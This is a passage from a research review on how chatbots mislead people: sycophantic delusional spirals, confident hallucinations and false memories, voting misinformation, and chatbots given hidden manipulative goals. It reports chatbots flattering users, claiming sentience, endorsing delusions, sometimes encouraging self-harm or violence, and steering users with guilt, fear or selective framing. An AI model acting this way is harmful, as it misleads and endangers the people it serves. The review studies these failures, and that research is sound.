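*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a closely related mechanism, in which a user is trying to discover a pattern and tells the chatbot her guess. The chatbot then gives her examples chosen to fit the guess, whereas an honest source would draw them from the world. For example, she might guess that the rule behind some number sequences is "even numbers" when it is really "any increasing numbers". The chatbot might offer 2, 4, 6 and then 10, 12, 20. Both sequences follow the real rule, but they also fit her guess, so they can't show her that it is too narrow. She grows more confident without getting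 closer to the truth, even if she had no wish to be proved right.

### Why a warning does not always work

The informed user starts by treating every value of π as equally likely. After each reply, she revises both her estimate of π and her belief about vaccines. If the chatbot agrees with her when she says that vaccines are dangerous and again when she says that they are safe, she can tell that it is flattering her, and she discounts its replies. This keeps her belief near 50%, so she avoids the false belief but doesn't learn the truth either.

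She has difficulty telling whether a run of agreement means that the chatbot is flattering her or that she is right. At moderate values of π, enough replies are honest that she trusts the chatbot somewhat, so an unlucky run of flattering ones can mislead her. If the chatbot invents evidence and π is 0.6 or more, its flattery becomes regular enough for her to recognise, and spirals become less common.

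Flattery is harder to detect when the chatbot is truthful. When the user says that vaccines are dangerous, both pieces of evidence suggest they are safe 36% of the time, so the chatbot has to contradict her, which makes it look independent. This is probably why informed users fell into more spirals with the truthful chatbot than with the one that invented evidence. Naive users fell into more spirals with the one that invented evidence.

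The warning in the model is also stronger than most real warnings. PPC Land points out that the European Union's disclosure rules require a chatbot to identify itself as a machine, but users don't learn from this how it selects its replies.

### What the model leaves out

The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* notes that the model reduces complex beliefs to a yes-or-no question and that the real frequency of spirals is unknown. The simulated percentages depend on settings the researchers chose for plausibility, such as the 50% starting point. The researchers acknowledge that users who start out more confident of the truth fall into fewer spirals, although the differences between the conditions remain similar.

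The value of π for real chatbots is also uncertain. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Fanous and colleagues that measured sycophancy at 50 to 70% in leading models. But in more recent tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, some models hardly ever agreed inappropriately. Neither study measured π exactly, because when the simulated chatbot flatters, it does so as effectively as it can, while a real one may agree half-heartedly.

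The researchers treat their ideal user as an upper limit on human resistance, so if she can be misled, real people can be too. This is a good argument against blaming victims for careless thinking, but it is weaker as a prediction, because she is ideal only in how she handles the evidence she gets. Unlike real people, she has no other source of information, no friends and no way to leave the conversation.

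Outside evidence can greatly weaken a false conviction. A user who is 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous would return to about 50% on seeing evidence that is a hundred times more likely if they are safe than if they are dangerous. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) presents another mathematical model, in which the chatbot's feedback also reflects external evidence, and strong enough evidence can reverse a spiral. This assumes that the user accepts the evidence, but in practice she may ask the same chatbot how to interpret it.

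Other people might also correct the user, or she might mislead them. *The Sycophancy Externality* (Konigsberg, 2026) extends Chandra and colleagues' model by adding a listener who talks to the user afterwards and trusts her. At a high sycophancy rate, about 45% of naive users became deluded, while almost no informed users did. Yet the informed users distorted their listeners' beliefs 85 to 95% as much as the naive ones did. Konigsberg attributes this to the informed users' moderate, reasonable-sounding views, which give the listener no cause for suspicion.

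Konigsberg measures distortion by comparing the listener's beliefs with what they would have been if the user had talked to an impartial chatbot, which partly explains this result. An informed user who has learned to ignore a flattering chatbot remains undecided, so her listener doesn't learn the truth from her, and this counts as distortion. The listener also never changes the user's mind in this extension, so we can't use it to estimate how often friends would rescue someone from a spiral.

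The simulated user has no motives, such as wanting to be a genius or to have discovered something, and she gets no pleasure from agreement. Real users may have these motives and enjoy agreement, and some who notice the flattery accept it as harmless or even welcome it. Real users can also close the window at any time, which protects most people but not those who want to keep talking. Researchers need records of real conversations to see how these factors work in practice.

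### The transcripts of 19 users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some volunteered through a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people harmed by AI, or through journalists who had investigated their stories. Where the researchers knew the model, most of the conversations were with GPT-4o.

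The researchers read samples of the logs and listed 28 behaviours to look for. They then used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to check every message for these behaviours. In a sample of 560 judgements, the model's answer matched that of the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. The raters often disagreed with one another too, understandably, since a strange message may be a sincere belief, a metaphor or part of a story.

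Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. About half of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half involved discussions of whether the AI was sentient. The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages and attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. One told a user that his latest insight was the kind of thing that becomes intellectual property worth billions.

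More than 80% of chatbot messages showed some sign of sycophancy, or more than 70% if each participant counts equally. These figures don't estimate π, because the researchers counted restating what the user had said as a sign of sycophancy, and a chatbot can restate a question before answering it without endorsing anything. Restatement alone appeared in 36.3% of chatbot messages.

The median conversation had only 14 messages. In Chandra and colleagues' model, a conversation of that length has seven rounds, too few to take anyone from 50% to 99%. But the participants had an average of about 250 conversations each and exchanged more than 20,000 messages. If the model's mechanism was at work, its effect must have built up over many conversations or in the few that were very long.

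The chatbots responded inconsistently to signs of danger. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, which they did in 69 messages, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred them to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. When users expressed violent thoughts about others, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts in about a third of cases.

The study cannot show how common such conversations are, because the participants selected themselves and the researchers excluded logs without evidence of delusions. It also had no comparison group, so it cannot show which of the behaviours are specific to spirals. Chatbots might restate and praise users' ideas just as often when helping with a school essay. The transcripts do show that commercial chatbots claimed to be sentient and endorsed delusions repeatedly, but not what these users would have believed if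 the chatbot had answered differently.

### Who influences whom

The users may have become deluded anyway, with the chatbots only echoing them. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, using logs from the same project, again from 19 people. They assumed that each delusional message makes further ones more likely, and that this effect fades over time. Messages from the user and the chatbot could each affect what either of them wrote later, which gives four paths of influence. The researchers estimated the strength and duration of each.

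This analysis fitted the logs much better when it allowed users and chatbots to influence each other than when it allowed only users to influence chatbots. Users had a strong immediate effect on chatbots, but that effect halved in less than one reply. Chatbots' effect on users was weaker at first but lasted nearly twice as long.

On average, the strongest influence was the chatbot's own earlier messages, which roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion. The chatbot's messages raised by about half the odds that the user's next message would endorse one, and the user's messages raised the odds for the chatbot's next message by about a quarter. Once a chatbot had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so without much further encouragement.

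In Chandra and colleagues' model, the simulated chatbot responds only to the user's latest opinion, so a user who changes her mind immediately gets support for her new view. A real chatbot that continues its own earlier story may keep presenting her with her old view.

This still does not prove cause and effect. Mehta and colleagues tested whether one party's messages helped to predict the other's, and something they did not measure could have driven both. For example, a shared game of make-believe would produce long runs of strange messages on both sides. Their findings cannot show how much of the users' conviction came from the chatbot, but they make the pure echo theory less likely. An experiment would provide stronger evidence, but it would mean deliberately trying to make people delusional.

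### Replaying the conversations with newer models

Researchers can, however, find out how a different chatbot would have replied to the same messages. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 stretches of conversation, most about 20 messages long, from 18 of the participants. They gave each tested model the real transcript up to one of the user's messages and had it write the next reply. For the user's next message, they again used the original transcript, so the tested model never continued from its own replies. Another language model, GPT-5.1, scored the replies for 16 behaviours.

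The researchers classed four behaviours as delusional: endorsing a delusion, claiming sentience, exaggerating the chatbot's abilities, and raising metaphysical themes such as awakening or cosmic consciousness. In the conversations chosen to test these behaviours, 86.2% of the original replies were delusional, compared with 15.6% of GPT-5.4's.

Better models explain only part of that fall. The researchers picked the worst stretches of conversation, so even the same model would probably do better on a second attempt. When they reran GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, its rate was 50.3%. The original chatbots may also have had standing instructions or stored memories that the test lacked. The fairer comparison is between 50.3% and 15.6%, which is still a large improvement.

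GPT-5.4's remaining delusional replies were mostly the milder kind. It introduced metaphysical themes in 41.1% of the replies tested for them, but endorsed a delusion in only 1.2% of those tested for that. Other companies' models did worse on most measures, as the table shows. Each column uses conversations the researchers chose for that behaviour.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Claimed sentience | Discouraged self-harm |
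|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original transcripts | 85.4% | 81.1% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o, rerun | 36.7% | 45.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, high reasoning | 19.8% | 24.2% | 17.7% |

In one test, a user noticed that a remembered event involving a car had never happened, and wondered whether the memory was a vision implanted to give them the feelings they had asked for. A Grok model endorsed this supernatural explanation, telling the user that it was exactly right and that the memory came from outside this timeline.

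Newer and larger models were not always safer. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave more delusional replies than the older GPT-4 Turbo, whose rate was 32.3%. The smallest Qwen model endorsed fewer delusions than a much larger Qwen model but discouraged self-harm in only 5.7% of replies. Letting a model reason at length before answering did not help much either. In one conversation, a user was talking about travelling the world to tell people about the chatbot's awakening. A Qwen model wrote in its reasoning that it should not claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense", then wrote that it could be alive within the story.

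These results could be wrong in either direction. The other models inherited GPT-4o's side of the conversation, which may make them look worse than they are because chatbots strongly follow their own earlier messages. A safer model might have corrected the user early on and never reached the point where the test begins. But the rerun of GPT-4o suggests that the test underestimates how badly chatbots behave in actual use. All the conversations come from 18 people. The newest models tested date from the first half of 2026, so the figures do not describe the latest products.

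### Long conversations weaken safeguards

Moore and colleagues also tested whether a model behaves differently when it is given more of the conversation. With the usual short extract, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies to users who had expressed suicidal thoughts. When the researchers added the preceding 350 messages, the failure rate rose to 41.1%. They could do this only in conversations that were long enough, so the two figures do not come from exactly the same set of conversations.

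The researchers controlled for how often the chatbot had already shown the same behaviour, because a long history might have this effect just by giving the model more bad examples to imitate. Each extra 100 messages still raised the rate of delusional replies by about four percentage points and lowered the rate at which models discouraged self-harm or violence by about four. Sycophancy did not clearly change.

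One possible reason is that models' assumptions about the user gradually change. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026), researchers had models state their assumptions about a simulated user during 20-turn conversations. All the models increasingly assumed that the user wanted emotional support and companionship, and that the user was better informed than the model. Such assumptions would probably make a model less likely to correct the user.

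Comfort can also be riskier when the user is delusional. In the simulated conversations in *Lost in Delusion* (2026), 28 to 38% of the validating replies that open-source models gave to distressed users were unsafe. When the user was also delusional, 73 to 81% were. Saying "that must be terrifying" to someone who believes that neighbours are poisoning the water is kind, but it leaves the belief unchallenged. The researchers argue that each such reply makes it harder for the chatbot to step in later.

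Most safety tests would miss this, because they score a model on single replies. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) points out that each reply may look harmless while the whole conversation shows someone losing touch with reality. It instead uses a scripted conversation in which the user's delusion grows step by step, so that all models face the same deterioration.

Simulated users may not behave like real ones. In one conversation in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), the simulated user agreed to call a crisis line, then kept chatting from the ambulance and the hospital. Few real patients would do that, but GPT-5 kept responding encouragingly, with no sign that it had detected anything odd. The researchers acknowledge that they had not calibrated their simulated user against real conversations.

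Longer tests could also measure whether a chatbot can recover after a bad reply. Mehta and colleagues recommend this because some bad replies are inevitable among the billions that chatbots send each week and, judging by the logs, one tends to lead to more. Developers may be able to interrupt this process. In *AI Psychosis* (2026), researchers adjusted the chatbot's replies according to how delusional the user's current message seemed, which substantially weakened the escalation. A commercial version would need a reliable way to recognise delusions, but the human raters of the 19 transcripts often disagreed about which messages contained one.

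## How confident errors enter people's beliefs and memories

A chatbot can also mislead people by confidently stating something false, even when it isn't flattering their opinions or pursuing a goal of its own. For example, a voter who asks when the polls close may miss her chance to vote if the chatbot gives her the wrong time.

### Invented facts and false precision

Language models produce text by predicting likely words, and a false sentence can be as likely as a true one. The resulting inventions are commonly called hallucinations. The philosopher Lucy Osler gives several examples in *Hallucinating with AI* (2025). In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer used ChatGPT for legal research, and the judge found that his brief contained made-up citations and quotations. In 2025, Anthropic's law firm used Claude to format citations, and Claude introduced errors that came to light in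 court. Some philosophers prefer the word "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense of statements made with indifference to the truth, because a language model perceives nothing and so cannot hallucinate.

The same process can produce exact figures for things nobody can know. If a bank's customer asks what savings rates will be in three years, a chatbot can write "3.4%" as easily as "nobody knows". Such a precise figure suggests that the chatbot calculated it, when it didn't.

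A chatbot can also make confident claims about what an absent person thinks or feels. Suppose a user describes a quarrel with her sister and asks why the sister has stopped replying. The chatbot has only the user's account, but it may answer that the sister feels guilty and is avoiding her. The user may then act on this guess as if it were knowledge. She can't look up the answer as she could a date, because only her sister can tell her whether the guess is right.

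### Why the errors are hard to notice

People who are unsure of something often hesitate, speak vaguely or offer to look it up, and listeners use these cues to decide how much to believe. A chatbot may write in the same fluent, assured tone whether it is right or wrong. When Schaul and Duncan (2026) asked Claude about an address in Wyoming for *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, a *Washington Post* investigation, it wrote "Here's what I can confirm" and named two people as candidates for the US Senate. Both were real politicians, but one was running for state treasurer and the other for superintendent of public instruction. A reader who recognised the names would have had more reason to believe the answer.

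*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests that fluent language may worsen automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Explicit expressions of certainty can mislead people further. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports an experiment with hard trivia questions, such as the capital of Kiribati. Bilingual participants saw each question with only the opening words of a model's answer, so they had to judge it mostly by how confident it sounded. The risk that they would rely on wrong answers was high in every language tested, and nearly 1.6 times as high in Japanese as in English. Developers therefore cannot assume that wording that conveys the right degree of doubt in English will do so in translation.

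### How often people accept wrong answers

In an experiment in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants answered questions with the help of a chatbot called Theta. When Theta was wrong, only about 25% of their answers were correct. They were also slightly more confident than when Theta was right (average rating 5.10 against 4.82), asked follow-up questions less often (29% against 34%) and spent about eight seconds less on each question.

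The researchers suggest that Theta's wrong answers may have matched what people already believed. If so, some participants would have made the same mistakes without Theta, and the 25% figure overstates its influence. But Theta would still have done harm by seeming to confirm mistakes that participants might otherwise have checked.

People have some ability to detect a model's errors. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants moved towards a model's guess less when it was wrong than when it was right. But there was no evidence that people working with the model were more accurate than the model alone. In an exploratory analysis, showing participants arguments for both possible answers was associated with better accuracy when the model's guess was wrong.

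Some people doubt a chatbot's answer but do not act on their doubt. In a laboratory experiment described in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), researchers planted plausible errors in a chatbot's answers and measured how much these influenced what participants submitted. The 77 participants answered a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip, with a search engine available on the same screen. According to a summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), those who relied on the chatbot most tended to copy whole paragraphs, skip the step of understanding the task, and accept misinformation despite hesitating over it.

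### Voting information in the 2026 midterms

Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI services with common questions taken from Google's search suggestions. Gardner (2026), the group's founder, reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that in an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. About a third of Claude's answers on voting were outdated or wrong, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

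*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) found similar problems in an earlier test. In June 2026, the researchers asked six models 15 ordinary voting questions for each of ten states. Of the English answers, 29% were incomplete, outdated or inaccurate, and 12% could have seriously misled a voter. Meta's model twice gave the wrong date for election day. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time, compared with 61 to 66% for four of the other models. The researchers chose the states partly because their rules were changing or in dispute, so the error rates are probably higher than the national average. They tested five of the six models through developer interfaces.

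They then asked leading questions that contained false or misleading claims about elections, for example about voting machines. No model endorsed more than 4% of these claims in English, but the models often made mistakes of their own. Training a chatbot to contradict its users more often would not correct these mistakes, such as a wrong deadline.

We cannot use these tests to estimate how often chatbots are wrong in general, because elections are a narrow subject. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that they accounted for about 0.5% of Claude's US conversations in a one-week sample.

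### Disclaimers and citations

Schaul and Duncan had six chatbots write more than 3,000 voter guides for addresses across the country. Nearly half of the guides did not say which congressional district the address was in, and 22% of those that did named the wrong one. The chatbots usually warned that their information might be wrong, or directed voters to an official website, but often only below a long and partly incorrect answer. Such a general warning also doesn't help the reader work out which part is wrong. Expressions of doubt are useful only if they appear more often with wrong answers than with right ones.

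Citations let a reader check an answer, but they don't make it reliable. De la Fuente and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's citation habits and its accuracy. In one of the *Post*'s tests, ChatGPT placed a county in Georgia in the wrong district and cited a website that labels much of its content as AI-generated. Anyone who followed the link would have found the same mistake. The site's owner, who described himself to the newspaper as "just a guy with a laptop", has since corrected it. These tests examined the chatbots' answers, not readers' reactions, so they don't show whether citations make people more careful or more trusting.

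When the *Post* asked the companies about its findings, Amazon said it had found the cause of Alexa's errors and paused its voter guides. Microsoft said it was looking into the results. OpenAI said it fixes problems when it learns of them, and Anthropic said it had strengthened its safeguards. Both also cited partnerships with Democracy Works, which supplies official voting information, but Schaul and Duncan note that the partnerships had not prevented significant errors.

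### How a suggestion becomes a memory

Confident errors can also change what people remember. Psychologists have studied this since long before chatbots, mostly using a method associated with Elizabeth Loftus, in which participants watch an event, receive misleading information about it, and then answer questions about what they saw. Even small changes in wording can affect their answers. *Visual memory*, a review article, describes an experiment in which Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car crashes. Those asked how fast the cars were going when they "contacted" each other estimated 32 miles per hour on average, compared with 41 for those asked about cars that "smashed".

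A leading question can introduce a falsehood without stating it. Suppose robbers arrived at a shop on foot, and an interviewer asks a witness whether there was a security camera outside the shop where the robbers left their car. The witness thinks about the camera, takes the car for granted, and may later remember a car. *Time in mind*, another review, sets out three possible explanations. The suggestion may overwrite the original memory, or both may survive with the suggestion easier to recall. She may also remember both but forget where each came from, so that she thinks she saw a car she only heard about.

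In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested how chatbots affect false memories. They showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery and randomly assigned them to four groups. The control group went straight to the memory test. The other three groups first answered 25 questions, five of them misleading. One group answered in a written survey, another with a chatbot that followed a fixed script, and the third with a chatbot that used a language model to comment on each answer. The researchers had instructed the language-model chatbot to agree with participants. If a participant accepted a misleading question's suggestion that there had been a car, the chatbot praised their attention to detail and added that the camera had probably recorded it.

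The table shows the average number of false memories per person, out of five.

| Group | Immediately afterwards | One week later |
|---|---:|---:|
| Control | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Written survey | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| Chatbot that commented on answers | 1.82 | 1.84 |

The commenting chatbot initially produced more than three times as many false memories as the control condition. After a week, it was less than twice as many, because the control group's errors had increased. The chatbot's users also remained more confident in their false memories than the control group did.

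Most of the chatbot's extra effect seems to have come from its comments. The scripted chatbot did not differ significantly from the survey, while the one that commented on people's answers produced significantly more false memories than either. Loftus, who worked on the study, told The Atlantic (*Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality*) that giving people feedback about their answers will affect them. Because the chatbot's feedback was flattering as well as false, the experiment can't separate the effect of confident error from that of sycophancy. The researchers designed the chatbot to mislead, so their figures do not show how often ordinary chatbots create false memories.

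A later experiment tested false information without telling the chatbot to praise people's answers. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read an article, then assigned each person to read an honest or misleading summary, discuss the article with an honest or misleading chatbot, or do neither. The misleading versions mixed false details with true ones. People who had talked to the misleading chatbot falsely remembered the most details. They also correctly remembered the fewest, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*.

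The evidence on misleading summaries is less clear. According to the study's abstract, they increased false memories, but Hedrih reports that the increase was too small to rule out chance. Each group had only 36 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. A summary could create a false memory much as a leading question does, because a reader who recognises most of the details may later forget that one of them was not in the original article.

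People can lose track of a chatbot's contribution even when nobody is trying to mislead them. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) asked 184 people which ideas and texts they had produced alone and which with AI help, and found that they misremembered. Someone who forgets that a claim came from a chatbot loses a reason to check it.

Talking to a chatbot can sometimes improve memory. Dando and Adam (2025), in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, found that mock witnesses remembered more in a later interview if they had first given a brief account to a chatbot. The interviewer's questions and responses probably matter more than whether it is a machine. Warnings about misinformation also help, but *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment* notes that they rarely eliminate its effect. It adds that a juror may remember a false detail without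 letting it affect the verdict.

### Shared delusion and misplaced trust

Osler argues that people can hallucinate *with* an AI system, as well as be misled by one. She draws on theories of distributed cognition, which hold that thinking can extend across a person and their tools. In the best-known example, from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, a man called Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes addresses in a notebook and consults it as other people consult their memories. Clark and Chalmers conclude that the notebook is part of his memory. Osler sees this as a matter of degree that depends on how much Otto trusts the notebook, how easily he can reach it and how closely it is tailored to him.

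She then imagines Otto using a chatbot that stores his past conversations. When he asks for his favourite places in New York, the chatbot includes an invented "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art", and he searches Manhattan for a museum he thinks he remembers. An AI-generated photograph of him at the museum might even give him a false memory of visiting it. Some experimental evidence supports this last step. In a study by MIT Media Lab researchers, AI-generated videos based on AI-edited images roughly doubled people's false recollections of the original pictures.

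Misplaced trust explains most of this case. Otto relied on a bad source, as he might have relied on a guidebook with a misprint. Osler's account helps explain why telling Otto to check his memory would not work, since he checks it by asking the chatbot. But we can accept that without deciding whether the chatbot is literally part of his mind.

In her other main example, a real case, the false belief began with the user. In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail believed he was an assassin from the *Star Wars* universe. He told Sarai, his chatbot girlfriend on the companion app Replika, that he planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Sarai called the plan "very wise" and told him he was well trained. On Christmas Day he entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, and police arrested him. An assessment found that he was suffering from psychosis.

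Osler argues that the chatbot Sarai was both a tool that Chail used to develop his plan and a companion whose approval made his delusion feel like a shared reality. Misplaced trust describes this case less well, because Chail did not get the belief from Sarai. Repeated agreement could explain why he became more certain, and Osler adds that agreement carries more weight when it seems to come from someone.

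The experiments by Cheng and colleagues offer some evidence against this, since neither labelling a reply as human nor making its tone warmer clearly increased the effect of flattery. But those participants read a single reply about an imagined quarrel, while Chail had talked to Sarai for weeks and asked whether it still loved him. Nobody can tell from his case alone what he would have done without Sarai.

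The two examples also call for different remedies. Live Science's *AI hallucinations work both ways, study shows* lists better fact-checking and less sycophancy among Osler's proposals. Fact-checking could have kept Otto from searching for the museum, but Chail needed a chatbot that would challenge what he told it.

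## How a system with a hidden goal changes beliefs and choices

A chatbot that gives a voter the wrong deadline usually does so by accident. But the company that runs a chatbot can also steer users deliberately, by writing a goal into standing instructions that users do not see. The bank in the earlier example could do this with a one-line instruction to move customers into five-year accounts.

The company can also tell the chatbot which techniques to use. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied eight manipulative techniques, which they call cues. Two of them, guilt and pressure to follow the crowd, appeared in the bank example. If the customer still hesitates, the chatbot could exaggerate the danger of inflation to frighten her, falsely claim that the offer ends tonight, or promise a return that nobody can guarantee. It could also vilify people who advise against the account, cast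 doubt on the newspapers she reads, or suggest that she has misremembered what the branch told her.

The chatbot can steer her without any of these cues by choosing which facts to mention. For example, it could describe the drawbacks of every account except the one the bank wants to sell.

### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

Akbulut and colleagues studied 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, across three topics (public policy, finance and health). Participants first gave their position on a scale from 0 to 100. In public policy, they said how strongly they supported a proposal, such as replacing India's farm subsidies. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two supplements, one more effective and the other less likely to cause side effects.

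About a third of the participants then read information cards, while the others chatted with Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. In one version, the model's standing instructions gave it a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, and told it to use manipulative cues. In the other, they gave it the goal without telling it to use those cues, and told it not to deceive people or invent information. The cards also favoured one side, so the experiments compare a chatbot with one-sided reading, not with no influence.

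Afterwards, participants gave their position again and made two decisions. The first was whether to make a commitment that cost no money, such as signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser. The second was what to do with a small bonus, which they could donate to a campaign group, stake on their investment plan or give up for a trial of the supplement. The researchers had invented the groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end.

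The table shows how many people responded in each way, calculated from the researchers' counts. "Strengthened" covers people who started neutral or on the promoted side and moved at least half the remaining distance towards the promoted end of the scale. "Switched sides" covers people who started on the opposite side and crossed the midpoint.

| Subject and response | Cards | Chatbot given only the goal | Chatbot told to use cues |
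|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Policy: strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
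| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The chatbot had its largest effects in finance. In public policy, both versions of the chatbot changed more beliefs and won more signatures than the cards did, and the two versions did not differ significantly. The small rise in donations could be due to chance.

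On health, the chatbot given only the goal strengthened fewer people's beliefs than the cards did. Participants found the chatbot more repetitive and less knowledgeable on this subject, perhaps because the model's safeguards made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, possibly because they looked like reviews from other users. Neither version of the chatbot clearly affected what people did about the supplements.

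Results in India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more willing to commit themselves and to spend money on policy and health, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. A company that tests its chatbot only on British users therefore cannot assume the same results elsewhere.

### Why frequency and success need separate measures

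Akbulut and colleagues used another language model to look for manipulative cues in the public policy conversations. It found at least one in 30.3% of the chatbot's replies when the chatbot was told to use them, and in 8.8% when it was given only the goal. The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and vilifying others. The chatbot therefore sometimes used manipulative cues without being told to, but using them more than three times as often did not make it significantly more successful.

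Both percentages depend on the model that did the checking, which was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on a set of borderline ones. The researchers also measured cues only in public policy. In health, the chatbot told to use cues did get more people to switch sides than the other version, so manipulative instructions sometimes make a chatbot more persuasive.

Some cues may backfire. People's beliefs and behaviour tended to change less when the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, while their beliefs tended to change more when it vilified others or cast doubt on their sources. These are only correlations, and a chatbot might appeal to fear mainly when someone is already resisting, which would make fear look less effective than it is.

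A safety test that only counted cues would rate the goal-only version as much safer, even though it changed policy views about as much. A test that only measured changes of mind would miss failed guilt trips, which still count as process harm. It would also count honest arguments that succeeded, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call this measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy.

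Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, found a similar mismatch in everyday advice. They had 1,035 people ask a chatbot about matters such as loneliness, investing or privacy. Some of the chatbots had a hidden goal, such as making a lonely user more dependent on AI. The researchers then applied four existing automated methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion, but the results did not correlate with how far people's beliefs had moved. Users may still benefit from learning about the tactics, since Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, found 78% less belief shift among people who saw the tactics exposed during the chat.

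### Hidden goals in shopping and personal advice

A shop has a commercial reason to give its chatbot a hidden goal. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first, 22.4% of people chose one, about what would be expected by chance. The figure was slightly higher, at 26.8%, with a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. When the researchers told the chatbot to promote the sponsored books, it rose to 61.2%.

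The chatbot praised nearly all the sponsored books, but the best predictors of its success were the ways it made the other books less appealing. It added caveats and warnings to them, or described them so flatly that readers had little reason to want them. It rarely needed to lie, so a reader could check every sentence about a book and still miss the bias, which lies in the comparison between books.

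Only 22.3% of these readers noticed any bias. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, it was less persuasive (40.7%), but even fewer readers noticed (14.6%). Labelling the sponsored books and warning readers beforehand lowered the original 61.2% only to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The experiment provides less evidence about whether readers were worse off. The researchers had picked the sponsored books at random from titles that matched the search, so they were probably as suitable as the rest. Readers were also about as likely to keep their book instead of taking a dollar, whichever system they had used. After the researchers revealed the steering, the share who kept their book was about five percentage points lower. The steering was therefore mainly a process harm, though a real shop could promote books that cost more or suit the reader less.

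*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which the promoted options were deliberately bad. The 233 participants imagined either buying something, such as a fitness tracker, or dealing with an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario offered one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful trackers included one that might not exist and one with a subscription that would exceed the buyer's budget. The harmful responses to emotional problems were withdrawing, venting and self-blame.

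Participants rated the options, talked to a chatbot for at least 10 turns and rated them again. A neutral chatbot tried to help the user. A manipulative one, built on GPT-4o, had instructions that awarded it 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third had the same scoring system and a list of manipulation strategies from psychology.

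| Chatbot | Moved to a harmful option: purchases | Moved to a harmful option: emotional problems |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden goal and list of strategies | 59.6% | 41.5% |

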